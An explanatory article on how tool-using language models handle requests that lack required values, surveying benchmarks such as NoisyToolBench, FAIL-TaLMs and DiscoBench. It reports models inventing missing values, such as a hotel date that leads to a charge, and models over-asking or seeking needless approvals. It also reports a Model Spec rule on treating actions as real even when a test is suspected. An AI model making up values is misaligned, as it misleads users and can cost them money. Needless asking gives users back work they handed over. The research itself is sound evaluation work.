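# How tool-using language models handle requests with missing information

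## What it means for a request to lack information a tool needs

A tool-using language model, such as Claude or GPT, can operate outside programs as well as write text. These programs, called tools, include weather services, company databases and hotel booking systems. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that holds a value for each parameter it uses. A parameter is a named slot, such as a city or a date. People often leave some of these values out of their requests. For example, "Book me a hotel in Lisbon" gives the model no date, whether or not the person has chosen one.

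When a request lacks information a tool needs, the model can ask the user, look the value up, use a default, make a value up, or decline the task. A made-up date may leave a traveller paying for a booking in the wrong week. A needless question does less harm, but people hand over tasks to avoid thinking about them, and a model that asks about everything gives most of the work back. Researchers measure how models choose among these responses and whether training can improve the choice.

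### How a tool call works

A developer first describes the tool to the model in a schema, which holds the tool's name, its purpose, its parameters and their types, and a list of the parameters that a call must include. The example here, a tool named book_hotel, follows the format that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, sets out in its documentation for developers:

```json
{
  "name": "book_hotel",
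  "description": "Books a hotel room and charges the user's card.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "city": {"type": "string"},
      "check_in": {"type": "string", "format": "date"},
      "nights": {"type": "integer"},
      "room_type": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["single", "double", "suite"],
        "description": "If omitted, the hotel books a double."
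      }
    },
    "required": ["city", "check_in", "nights"]
  }
}
```

City, check-in date and number of nights are required parameters, so the call is invalid if any of them is missing. Room type is optional, and its description gives a default.

The API, which connects the developer's software to the model, places this schema before the user's message in the model's input. The model then generates an ordinary reply, a tool call, or a reply followed by a call, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Separate software reads the call, runs the function in the booking system, and adds the result to the conversation. The model continues from there and may make further calls before it hands the turn back to the user. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public document on how the company's models should behave, describes the same loop.

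Given "Book me a hotel in Lisbon", a model could write this:

```json
{
  "name": "book_hotel",
  "input": {"city": "Lisbon", "check_in": "2026-12-11", "nights": 2}
}
```

The call is valid because it has all three required values, the date is in the right format, and the number of nights is a whole number. But only the city came from the user. The model invented a Friday in December and a two-night stay. The booking system receives only the call, not the conversation, so it charges the card. This is guessing, which means filling in a missing value without support from the request, the context or a stated default.

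A good clarifying question would have been "What date do you want to check in, and for how many nights?" It covers both missing details in one message and omits the city, which the user gave, and the room type, which has a default. Also asking for the city would be over-asking, which means requesting information the model already has, could look up, or does not need.

Clarifying questions are easy to confuse with confirmation questions, which seek permission for an action whose details are already known. If the user had given the dates, "Shall I go ahead and charge your card?" would be a confirmation question. A question falls between the two when a model invents the dates and then asks, "Shall I book 11 to 13 December?" It is worded as a request for permission, but it effectively seeks the missing dates by suggesting an answer, which the user can correct before being charged. Test designers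 have to decide how to count such questions.

### Gaps that look alike

Several kinds of request leave a slot unfilled, or seem to, and they call for different responses.

| Situation | Example, with book_hotel available | Response that fits |
|---|---|---|
| A required value is absent | "Book me a hotel in Lisbon" | Ask for the date and the number of nights |
| A value has several readings | "Book me two nights in Portland from 9 January" | Ask which Portland, Oregon or Maine |
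| The model can look up or infer the value | "Book me a hotel in Lisbon for the conference in my calendar", with a calendar tool also available | Look it up |
| An optional value is absent and has a default | The user does not mention a room type | Use the default |
| No suitable tool exists | "Rent me a car in Lisbon" | Decline and say why |

The missing information is harder to notice in the Portland request than in the Lisbon one. The Lisbon request leaves the date slot empty, so a model could find the gap by checking the required parameters. But "Portland" fills the city slot. Recognising that clarification is needed requires knowing that there are two well-known Portlands and noticing that nothing in the conversation favours either.

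The schema is also an imperfect guide to what the user needs. A developer marks a parameter as required because the function fails without it, but an optional parameter can matter just as much to the user. A father who wants a room for himself and two children cares about the room type, because the default double would serve him badly. The schema can also omit something the user needs. Anthropic's documentation page *Strict tool use* includes a sample flight search tool that requires a destination and a departure date, with the number of passengers optional. The sample request, for flights to Tokyo on 1 June 2026, is complete according to the schema, but the tool has no parameter for the departure city, which a traveller would need to specify. A test that removes a required parameter and checks whether the model asks for it has a clear right answer, but it misses gaps like these.

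The difference between inferring and guessing is one of degree. In another sample request on the same page, a user wants help planning a trip for two from New York to Paris, departing on 1 June. The hotel search requires a city and a check-in date, and the user stated neither explicitly. Paris is a safe inference, but the check-in date is less certain. Flights from New York to Paris mostly run overnight, so 2 June is better supported, and a model that copied 1 June would be using the wrong date. Few people would want to be asked about this during a search, because the model can repeat the search with another date. A question is worth the interruption before a booking that the traveller cannot cancel.

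When no suitable tool exists, asking a clarifying question is a mistake because no answer would help. If a model has no tool for renting cars, asking "From what date do you need the car?" leads the user to expect a rental. It is also a mistake to use the closest available tool and book a hotel instead. In the 2025 text of the Model Spec, OpenAI tells the model to say explicitly when it cannot fulfil an instruction, then carry out the rest of the request, or refuse if it cannot proceed. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in August 2026.

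### Why a model may guess

One possible explanation for why models guess missing values is that developers first train them to continue text by predicting the next token from the tokens so far. After the characters that open a check-in field, the next tokens are likely to be a date, and hardly ever a remark that nobody has supplied one. Once a model has begun a call, a guess is therefore the fluent continuation. This explanation is conjecture. It is consistent with how models are trained, but on its own it doesn't explain why some models stop and ask, so later training must be able to make guessing less likely.

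A second explanation concerns that later training. Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) observe in *When2Call* that public datasets for teaching tool use contain many examples of calling a tool and few of asking or declining, which they think is the likely reason models call tools too readily. Models they trained on added examples of asking and declining scored higher on their test, which supports part of the explanation. The claim that a scarcity of such examples made other developers' models guess remains conjecture, because most developers do not publish their training data.

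The third explanation is that the checks software applies to a call can't establish where a value came from. A schema check can establish only that the call fits the schema, for example that a date is a date and that no required field is missing. Anthropic's strict mode applies the schema while the model is writing, and the API allows only tokens that keep the call consistent with it. In Anthropic's example, a booking system needs the number of passengers as an integer. Without strict mode, the model might write the string "two" or "2", and the function might break. Strict mode ensures that the field holds the integer 2, but the model could write that integer even if the user had never said how many people were travelling.

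These checks test only the form of a call, which follows from how they work. There is some reason to suspect that they also make guessing more common, but this is conjecture. Without strict mode, a model that lacks a date can leave the field out, and the developer can see that the call failed. With strict mode, the model cannot complete a call to book_hotel without entering something in the shape of a date. A developer could relax this requirement by letting the field hold a value such as "unknown" and writing the booking function to handle it. Catching an invented date would take a different check, one that compares each value in the call with what the user wrote.

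A model may guess at missing information because a developer's setting prevents it from asking. Anthropic lets developers choose whether the model may call a tool, must call one of the available tools, or must call a particular tool. By default the model decides. Anthropic's documentation says that when a developer forces a call, the API starts the model's output so that no ordinary text can come before the call, even if the prompt asks for some. It follows that a model asked to "Book me a hotel in Lisbon" cannot ask for the dates first. Anthropic also recommends combining a forced call with strict mode to guarantee a call that matches the schema. For the Lisbon request, this guarantees a correctly formatted booking call with dates the user never gave. Claude Mythos Preview rejects forced calls, and they do not work with the feature that lets Claude models reason before answering. Anyone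 comparing how often models ask should first check whether the set-up allowed them to.

### Question recall and question precision

A model can fail to ask for information it needs, or it can ask unnecessary questions. Two measures from search engine research track these errors separately, which a count of the model's questions cannot do. Question recall is the share of gaps the model asks about, counting only gaps that the user alone can fill. Question precision is the share of the model's questions that address a real gap.

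Suppose that book_hotel also required the number of guests and the name of the main guest, and that the user is booking for colleagues. "Book me a hotel in Lisbon" now leaves four gaps: date, nights, number of guests and name. The model asks five questions. Three of them concern the date, the nights and the number of guests. The fourth is which city the user wants, which the request already states, and the fifth is whether the guests like a sea view, for which the tool has no parameter. The model never asks for the name. Then:

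- question recall = 3 gaps asked about ÷ 4 gaps = 3/4
- question precision = 3 questions that address a gap ÷ 5 questions = 3/5

Precision and recall have the same numerator, 3, only because each useful question addressed a different gap. If two of the three useful questions had been about the date, the model would have covered only two gaps, and recall would have fallen to 2/4 while precision stayed at 3/5.

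Either measure is easy to maximise alone. A model that asks twenty questions, four of which cover the four gaps, has perfect recall but a precision of 1/5, while one that asks only for the date has perfect precision but a recall of 1/4. The usual way to combine the two is the harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either number is low. It is 2/3 for the model that asks five questions, 1/3 for the model that asks twenty, and 2/5 for the model that asks one.

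The definitions leave some decisions to the test designer. If a model asks nothing, its recall is zero and its precision is undefined because the formula divides by zero, so the designer has to pick a convention. The designer also has to decide whether "What date, and how many nights?" counts as one question or two. A broad request such as "Tell me everything about your trip" arguably covers every gap in a single question, and would score perfectly on both measures unless the designer requires something more specific. Both measures weigh all gaps equally, although a wrong date does more damage than a misspelled name. Neither measure depends on whether the model uses the answers correctly.

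### What developers say they want

In its guidance on choosing a model, Anthropic recommends Claude Opus, its larger model, for complex tools and ambiguous requests because Opus "seeks clarification when needed". It recommends the small Haiku models for straightforward tools but warns that they "may infer missing parameters". This guidance describes a difference between products more than it sets a rule, and Anthropic gives no figures for the difference. The warning does place some responsibility on developers who connect a Haiku model to a tool that spends money, since they have been told that the model may guess missing values.

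The advice names Opus 4.8, and Anthropic has since released newer models. *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's document on one of them, lists the opposite fault among the problems developers may observe. Agents (models that carry out a task over many steps) may ask for approvals they don't need or hold back routine work. But requests for approval are confirmation questions. A model can ask permission too often and still make up a date, so this warning isn't evidence that the newer model is better at asking for missing values.

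In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". To avoid such misunderstandings, OpenAI says the assistant should work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". OpenAI also asks for extra care with tool calls whose effects are hard to reverse, such as sending an email.

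However, in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI wrote that when instructions are underspecified and the model is working as an agent, it expects the model to fill in details by itself while carefully controlling real-world side effects. Its guidance on side effects favours reversible steps and few bad surprises, balanced against finishing the task quickly. For the Lisbon traveller, this suggests that the model may search hotels for a plausible weekend without asking, but should get the real dates before it pays for a room. OpenAI leaves a good deal of room for other applications of the principle.

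The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI said that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address, while staying faithful to human intent. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, summarised the aim as understanding what people actually want instead of following their instructions word for word. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection explains how earlier conversations, stored memories and other context should inform the model's view of what a person intends. This widens the range of parameter values a model may infer. For example, a memory that the user always takes a single room could reasonably override a default of a double room, but it could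 not supply the check-in date.

According to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a line-by-line comparison of the new and old versions by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), the model should cover all the likely meanings of an ambiguous question if it can, and should seek clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative. The new version also limits inference, because a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines that person's agency. Control of side effects was a rule that nobody could override, and OpenAI has made it a default that users can explicitly set aside. A traveller who writes "any dates, just book something" can therefore let the model guess the dates.

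None of this establishes how often the models ask. Newsroom America reports OpenAI's statement that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and "as needed" is not a measurable threshold. Mowshowitz quotes a new rule, which users cannot override, that the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real even when the task shows signs of being a simulation or an evaluation. This rule bears directly on measurement, because a model that suspects the Lisbon hotel exists only inside a test is no more permitted to make up the dates than it would be for a real hotel.

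## NoisyToolBench: telling the model to ask before it calls a tool

The easiest remedy for guessing is to add a sentence or two to the prompt telling the model to check the request and ask about anything missing. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how well this works in *Learning to Ask*. In the paper's opening example, a user asks "How is the weather today?" without naming a place. The model fills in New York and reports sunshine, but the user is in London, where it is raining.

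The researchers built NoisyToolBench, a set of faulty requests, and ToolEvaluator, a program that answers the model's questions and grades the result. They tested eight models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and o3-mini. Developers have since replaced all eight with stronger models, so the scores apply only to that generation.

### Where the faulty requests came from

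Wang and colleagues wanted requests with the kinds of faults people make. They took 100 APIs in 49 categories, from sports to finance, from ToolBench, an earlier collection of real web services for testing tool use. Ten volunteers, all graduates who had used language models, wrote 1,000 requests for these APIs. The researchers then picked out the faulty requests by hand and sorted them into four types.

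| Fault | Share of faulty requests | Example | Expected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key information is missing | 56.0% | "Set an alarm to wake me up", with no time | Ask for it |
| A reference has several readings | 11.3% | Who directed "The Matrix", when there are several versions | Point out the versions and ask |
| The information is wrong | 17.3% | A Twitter login with a mistyped password | Ask for the correct details |
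| No available tool can do it | 15.3% | A rental car, when the only tool books hotels | Say so and make no call |

The first three examples are theirs; they give none for the last type.

These shares are rough because Wang and colleagues do not report how many of the 1,000 requests were faulty. The percentages match 84, 17, 26 and 23 out of 150, which would make 15% of the requests faulty, but larger totals could also fit. The volunteers also didn't need the tasks done, so they had less reason to give details than someone who has to get up at six and will probably mention the time when asking for an alarm. Omission is plausibly the most common fault, but the 56% figure is not an estimate for the general public.

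To build the test, the researchers took 200 clear requests from ToolBench and rewrote them to contain the four faults. For each request, they recorded the question a model should ask, the user's answer, and the calls the model should then make, including their values. A different person checked each entry, and the team redid any that caused disagreement. The accuracy scores on this set are all multiples of 0.02, which suggests that there are 50 requests of each type and that each request accounts for 0.02 of the score.

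Some of the expected questions are debatable. Most people who ask about "The Matrix" mean the 1999 film and would find the question tiresome. A mistyped password usually looks like any other password, so a model may have no reason to ask about it until the login fails. The four types also leave out two common situations in which a model should not ask, because it can look the value up or because the value is optional and has a default.

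### A user with two replies

Earlier researchers had people talk to the models, which is slow and hard to repeat. ToolEvaluator is a simple program that plays the user instead. When the model asks something, ToolEvaluator compares it with a stored question using a sentence transformer, a small model that turns sentences with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. If the similarity is above a threshold, ToolEvaluator sends the stored answer. Otherwise it sends a fixed refusal, "Sorry, I cannot provide additional information about this."

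If the stored question for the alarm is "What time should the alarm ring?", a model that asks "When do you want to wake up?" should get the time, and one that asks about ringtones should get the refusal. A person would answer "Could you give me more details?" with the time, but that question shares few words with the stored one, so the model may not get the time.

ToolEvaluator reports five measures:

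- **A1, the right question:** the share of requests for which the model asks the expected question at any point. When no tool fits, the model has to say so instead.
- **A2, the right call:** the share for which it makes all the expected calls with the correct values.
- **A3, the right final answer:** the share for which its last message gives the user what they asked for, using what the API returned. A run with no final answer fails.
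- **Redundant questions:** the average number of irrelevant or repeated questions per request.
- **Steps:** the average number of actions, counting replies, questions and calls.

A1 is close to question recall, with each request scored yes or no. The similarity check determines A1, and GPT-4o judges A2 and A3. The same check also determines which reply the model receives, so a model that asks a good question in unusual words fails A1 and then has to make the call without the missing value.

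Wang and colleagues had people grade 50 randomly chosen cases, and ToolEvaluator matched their judgments in 90% of them. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%. Wang and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so it is unclear whether the errors come from the similarity check or from GPT-4o.

### The added check

The Ask-when-Needed prompt adds a step before each call in the usual tool-use loop. In this step, the model must use the request and the API's documentation to decide whether the user has given enough information and whether that information looks correct.

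The prompt tells the model to ask about any detail that is missing or looks wrong. It also tells the model to reply with a set sentence, "Due to the limitation of the toolset, I cannot solve the question", if the tools cannot do the job. The prompt includes worked examples for the different faults. It instructs the model not to call a tool until it has everything it needs, but no software enforces this rule, and the model gets no extra training.

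The researchers added the check to two existing methods and ran each with and without it. The first, chain-of-thought prompting, has the model write out its reasoning before it acts. The second, a depth-first search over a decision tree, lets the model back up when a line of action fails and try another.

These results are for requests that lacked key information, with chain-of-thought prompting. Each pair gives the score without Ask-when-Needed, then with it. The last column applies only to runs with Ask-when-Needed.

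| Model | A1, right question | A2, right call | A3, right final answer | Redundant questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.74 → 0.74 | 0.36 → 0.44 | 0.22 → 0.24 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4 | 0.74 → 0.94 | 0.48 → 0.62 | 0.32 → 0.50 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o | 0.52 → 0.90 | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.34 → 0.36 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.44 → 0.70 | 0.40 → 0.52 | 0.20 → 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.22 → 0.86 | 0.18 → 0.40 | 0.10 → 0.18 | 0.42 |
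| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.24 → 0.54 | 0.26 → 0.50 | 0.20 → 0.50 | 0.18 |
| o3-mini | 0.00 → 0.78 | 0.16 → 0.54 | 0.16 → 0.52 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.10 → 0.80 | 0.22 → 0.52 | 0.16 → 0.34 | 0.16 |

The prompt gets models to ask. Averaged over the eight, A1 (asking) rises from 0.38 to 0.78, A2 (correct calls) from 0.32 to 0.52, and A3 (correct answers) from 0.21 to 0.38. The gain in correct calls is about half the gain in asking, and the gain in correct answers is somewhat smaller.

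The shrinkage is largest for GPT-4o. If there were 50 requests, the check produced 19 more right questions, five more right calls and one more right answer. The gain in calls could be chance, because it is 0.10 and its standard error is also about 0.10 if the two runs are treated as independent. The rise in A2 and A3 for every model in the table is stronger evidence that asking helps.

### Why more questions led to few more answers

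With the check, GPT-4o asked the right question for 45 of the 50 requests but made the right calls for only 29. So in at least 16 cases, the model got a call wrong even after ToolEvaluator had supplied the stored answer. It may have picked the wrong API, filled in another parameter incorrectly, or failed at a later call in a series. At least 11 of the 29 requests with correct calls still ended without a correct final answer.

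These models also struggled when nothing was missing. In a separate run on 200 clear requests, GPT-4o without the added check scored 0.54, so its 0.36 on incomplete requests should be compared with that, not with a perfect score. But this difficulty with clear requests can't be the whole explanation, because Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 0.60 on them and the check still raised its score on incomplete requests from 0.20 to 0.50, reversing most of the drop caused by missing information. The check reversed hardly any of GPT-4o's drop, and Wang and colleagues do not explain why.

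Without the check, o3-mini never asked an expected question, yet it made the correct calls for 16% of the requests. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its powerful reasoning. But reasoning can't recover a value that the request gives no hint of, so probably the value could be inferred, the guess was lucky, or GPT-4o judged leniently. Asking about a value the model would have got right anyway raises A1 but not A2.

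With the check, o3-mini rose from 0.00 to 0.78 on A1 and from 0.16 to 0.54 on A2. Only the prompt changed, so the model could already spot most of these gaps. Without the check, it also scored zero on the other three types of fault, including requests it should have declined. That looks more like a general tendency to proceed than 200 separate misjudgments. Wang and colleagues attribute invented values to next-token prediction, but their experiment doesn't test that explanation, and o3-mini's improvement shows that a prompt could largely override whatever training did.

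Later models still differ widely in how readily they ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports on 100 sessions per model of underspecified office tasks, where the model could use a tool to ask the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

The timing of a question may matter as much as whether the model asks it. When GPT-4 used the tree search on requests that lacked key information, its A1 barely changed with Ask-when-Needed (0.82 to 0.80), but its A2 rose from 0.16 to 0.56 and its average number of steps fell from 84 to 10. A1 gives full credit even when a question comes after many bad calls, and Ask-when-Needed rules out those calls. GPT-4 had probably been asking too late, after searching through calls built on guesses. Wang and colleagues did not vary the timing separately, so this is an inference.

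GPT-4o with chain-of-thought prompting asked the right question for only 0.18 of the ambiguous requests and 0.12 of those with wrong information, compared with 0.52 of those with a missing value. This fits the idea that a missing value is easier to notice than an ambiguous or wrong one, although GPT-4 did about equally well on missing and ambiguous values. The check raised GPT-4o's scores to 0.80 on ambiguous requests and 0.60 on those with wrong information. When no tool could do the job, its score rose from 0.10 to 0.92, but the prompt had supplied the sentence for declining, and an automatic grader may have missed refusals in the model's own words. With the check, GPT-4's rate of correct calls on ambiguous requests fell from 0.52 to 0.44.

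### Requests with nothing missing

Every request in the main set is faulty, so a model that opened each conversation with a question would do well on A1 and lose little on the other measures. Only the count of redundant questions penalizes unnecessary asking, and a higher count doesn't lower any accuracy score. Wang and colleagues also don't report this count for the runs without Ask-when-Needed, even though most of the models asked questions in those runs too. The results therefore can't show whether the prompt made the models' questions more or less wasteful.

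The published numbers allow a rough estimate of question precision if we assume one useful question for each request that passes A1. GPT-4o with chain-of-thought prompting and the check scores 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.62), or about 0.59, and GPT-4 scores 0.85. Gemini 1.5 Flash with the tree search passed A1 on 0.82 of requests, not far below GPT-4o, but its precision was about 0.13 because it asked 5.34 redundant questions per request, more than most real users would tolerate.

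Wang and colleagues reply that they left out clear requests on purpose, to isolate how models handle unclear ones, and that they tested clear requests separately. In their appendix, they report final-answer scores for four models on the 200 clear requests. With the added check, GPT-4o went from 0.54 to 0.51, DeepSeek-V3 stayed at 0.64, Claude 3.5 Haiku went from 0.60 to 0.64, and Gemini 1.5 Flash went from 0.36 to 0.40. Differences this small could all be noise. On 200 clear requests from another collection, ShortcutsBench, GPT-4o's rate of correct calls fell from 45.0% to 42.5%, Haiku's rose from 46.0% to 50.0%, and the other two models' rates did not change.

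This is fair evidence that the prompt does not stop models from finishing clear tasks, but weak evidence about over-asking, because the scores ignore any questions along the way. A model could ask for a city the user had already named, receive the fixed refusal, make the correct call and earn full marks. Measuring over-asking would require a count of questions on the clear requests, which the appendix does not give. In a small user study, five of the original volunteers rated the relevance and helpfulness of the model's questions at 4.2 out of 5 on average, but nobody asked them whether there were too many.

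Experiments on newer agents suggest that encouraging questions can also produce unnecessary ones. *Ambig-DS* (2026), a test of data science agents, compared a prompt that freely permits questions with a more conservative one. With the permissive prompt, agents asked many questions on ambiguous tasks but also on fully specified ones, where they mostly asked about style, restated what they had been told, or sought guidance outside the task. The conservative prompt cut these questions sharply but often suppressed necessary ones too. Similarly, in *iPrefBench*, a test of phone agents by Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026), adding a phase for questions before the work started raised Claude Sonnet 5's recall from 25.7% to 85.0% but lowered its precision from 60.4% to 42.5%.

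Some benchmarks penalize constant asking. *AgentAbstain* (2026) pairs tasks that have missing or ambiguous details with versions on which the agent should act without asking, so an agent that always asks fails one task in each pair. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) scores agents on the harmonic mean of precision and recall. By the rough estimate above, Gemini 1.5 Flash with the tree search would score about 0.23 on that measure, compared with 0.82 on A1.

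## FAIL-TaLMs and search agents: noticing a gap and still not asking

A model that never asks about a missing value may not have noticed the gap, or it may have noticed and gone ahead anyway. These two faults need different fixes. With a different prompt, o3-mini went from never asking to usually asking, which suggests that it could already notice most gaps. Similar evidence dates back to 2022, before most models used tools.

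### Classify, then ask

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2022), in *CLAM*, tested two versions of GPT-3 on trivia questions such as "When did he land on the moon?", where the user means the astronaut Alan Bean. By default, GPT-3 almost never asked who "he" was, and instead picked someone and answered. Yet it could reliably tell ambiguous questions from clear ones when the researchers asked it to classify them.

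CLAM, short for "clarify if ambiguous", uses this ability in two steps. The first step prompts the model with a few questions labelled as ambiguous or not, followed by the new question and the words "This question is ambiguous:". The ambiguity score is the probability the model gives to "True" as the next word. If the question counts as ambiguous, the second step adds a line saying that the bot needs to ask a clarifying question, and the model completes it. A second language model, which had the full question, played the user and replied.

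The test used 200 trivia questions, each in a clear and an ambiguous version. The stronger GPT-3 model got 34.25% of the 400 right by default, 37.5% when the prompt told it to ask about anything ambiguous, and 54.75% with CLAM. Making it ask every time did almost as well, at 53.5%, so nearly all of the gain came from asking, and the classifying step mostly prevented needless questions. The scores that Kuhn and colleagues give under different penalties for needless questions imply that, among the clear questions the model answered correctly, it had first asked something needless on 105 when forced to ask and on about 7 with CLAM.

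These gaps were easy to see. The researchers made most of them by replacing a name with a word or phrase like "he" or "this ocean", and the labelled examples in the prompt had the same kind of gap.

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) repeated the comparison on ten later models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, with 1,000 factual questions whose ambiguity is often subtler. When asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous, most models labelled the ambiguous ones correctly, often 60–80% of the time. When asked to answer those same questions, no model sought clarification more than about 5% of the time. But the 60–80% figure overstates how well the models could tell ambiguous questions from clear ones, because most of them also labelled many clear questions as ambiguous. A model that labelled every question as ambiguous would score 100% on the ambiguous ones.

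More recent models still rarely ask. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on real queries to a commercial assistant. The models asked a follow-up question on fewer than 11% of the queries that lacked important information, and larger models did not clearly do better.

### FAIL-TaLMs: requests with a value removed

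Treviño, Contant and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models*, studied the same problem in tool use. Their test set, FAIL-TaLMs, is built on free web services that need no login. GPT-4o wrote the code to call each service, and the team kept the 906 tools that worked. GPT-4o then wrote requests that needed these tools, and 575 complete requests remained after people checked them.

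FAIL-TaLMs made requests incomplete by manually deleting a value that a tool needed. For example, "What is the weather in Pittsburgh?" became "What is the weather?" Some requests had more than one value that could be deleted, which brought the total to 599 incomplete versions.

Before attempting a request, each model had to answer "yes", "no" or "IDK" (I don't know) when asked whether it had enough information. It skipped the request after a "no" and attempted it otherwise. Treviño and colleagues counted both "no" and "IDK" as awareness that information was missing. GPT-4o graded each final answer five times, and the majority grade decided whether it passed.

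| Model | Passed, complete requests | Aware, incomplete requests | Passed, incomplete requests | Said "yes" and passed, incomplete requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67% | 42% | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 18% | 36% | 33% |
| Qwen-72B | 54% | 8% | 40% | 31% |

The most aware of these models passed least often. This is less surprising given that the models had nobody to ask in these runs. A model that noticed a gap could either skip the request, which counted as a failure, or continue without the missing value. Claude skipped 8% of the incomplete requests and GPT-4o skipped 5%.

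Claude doubted 42% of the incomplete requests but only 6% of the complete ones, so it could tell them apart to some extent. Qwen doubted 8% of the incomplete requests and 6% of the complete ones, which is barely evidence that it noticed missing information. Qwen's pass rate is also suspect. The table implies that Qwen passed 9% of requests without having said "yes", but it doubted only 8% and skipped 5%, so that figure should be at most about 3%.

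### Unexpected success

Treviño and colleagues call the cases in the last column, where a model said it had enough information and then passed, "unexpected success". These cases make up most of the passes on incomplete requests, including 33 of the 36 percentage points in GPT-4o's pass rate. They could come about in at least three ways.

Sometimes a model can fill the gap with a sensible default. If the company's name is removed from a question, leaving "How is the stock performance today?", the model may report on the S&P 500, the most widely followed index of US shares. Many people asking that question would be content with the answer.

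Some defaults may also have been in the tool descriptions, since GPT-4o was told to include default values when it wrote the tools. In a sample description of a search tool for the Metropolitan Museum, the required search term defaults to "Impressionist paintings", and the sample request built on it asks for Impressionist paintings. If those words were deleted from the request, a model that saw this description could use the default without guessing.

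The model might also guess the missing information correctly. This is plausible for a large city but unlikely for a name. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the model to translate their name without giving it, and the model translates the words "my name".

The grader, GPT-4o, may also have been lenient. Its prompt included the request, the answer and the tools' output, but not the value that had been deleted from the request. If a model answered "What is the weather?" with a forecast for New York, the grader could not tell that the original request was about Pittsburgh. The team found that the grader agreed with people on 83.2% of 95 answers, but all 95 came from complete requests, and nobody has checked how strict it was on incomplete ones.

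Lenient grading is the most troubling explanation because it would inflate every pass rate on incomplete requests. Comparing the values in each model's calls with the values deleted from the request would help separate leniency from luck and good defaults, but Treviño and colleagues do not report this comparison.

### What an awareness question measures

Asking a model whether it has enough information prompts it to check for a gap, so this is a poor way to measure how often it notices gaps on its own. A model that answers "no" might otherwise have gone straight to the tool call. To measure spontaneous noticing, a researcher would have to give the model only the request and see whether it asks for the missing information, states an assumption, or mentions the gap in its reasoning.

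The wording in FAIL-TaLMs can also undercount models that notice a gap. The model is told to answer "yes" if it has the information, can get it with the tools, or can infer it. A model that noticed the missing company and settled on the S&P 500 should therefore answer "yes", which counts as unaware. "IDK" is hard to interpret too, since a model may be unsure about something other than the missing value. The 42% and 18% could be too high or too low as estimates of how often these models notice a gap unprompted.

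Spontaneous noticing would not guarantee a question either. In HiL-Bench, some agents write that they are stuck and submit their work anyway.

### Ask-and-Help

Treviño and colleagues then gave the models a person to ask, in a setup they call Ask-and-Help. The model reaches the person through a tool call, sending a question such as "What is your name?" and receiving the reply as the tool's output.

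| Model | Passed without help | Passed with Ask-and-Help | Requests on which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 61% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 61% | 58% |
| Qwen-72B | 40% | 48% | 29% |

With access to a person, Claude regained 30 of the 36 points it had lost to the missing values, and GPT-4o regained 25 of 32. The requests and models were the same in both runs, so this access probably caused the gains, although the unchecked grader scored both runs. The models may also have taken the tool for asking people as a hint that there was something to ask.

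GPT-4o asked on 58% of the incomplete requests but had expressed doubt on only 21% of them. This reverses the CLAM pattern, in which the model recognised gaps but did not ask. The wording of the awareness prompt probably explains part of the reversal. A model could answer "yes" rather than express doubt if its tools could supply the missing value, and the person was now one of its tools. Treviño and colleagues found no clear link between awareness and asking across models.

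Ask-and-Help did little for requests where the team had removed a complex tool instead of a value. Claude doubted that it had the right tools for 85% of these requests but asked for help on only 27%, and its pass rate fell from 9% to 7%. Not asking is reasonable if the missing tool is a rocket simulator, which a person can't easily replace. As with NoisyToolBench, the published results don't count questions asked on complete requests, so they can't show whether models ask too often.

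### Search agents that could have asked

Search agents answer questions by searching the web over many steps. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiscoBench, a test of what these agents do when a question turns out to be ambiguous partway through the search. One of its 211 questions concerns a work by the studio Pathea Games that "won an award". Two of the studio's games won awards, *My Time at Portia* and *My Time at Sandrock*. An agent that chooses *Portia* can continue to the next step without any sign of an error, but everything it finds from then on concerns the wrong game.

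Tao and colleagues divided each question into checkpoints, the intermediate facts an agent has to establish. At an ambiguous checkpoint, a simulated user gives a prepared clue if the agent asks a well-aimed question. For 146 ambiguous checkpoints that all nine compared models reached, the researchers grouped the runs by what the agent did there.

| What the agent did | Checkpoints passed, mean of nine models |
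|---|---|
| Searched, then asked the user | 93.4% |
| Guessed after at most three searches | 56.5% |
| Guessed after more than three searches | 51.9% |

These are success rates for single checkpoints, and the best model answered only 43.1% of whole questions correctly. The researchers call the middle row "DirectGuess", but it includes agents that searched up to three times before guessing.

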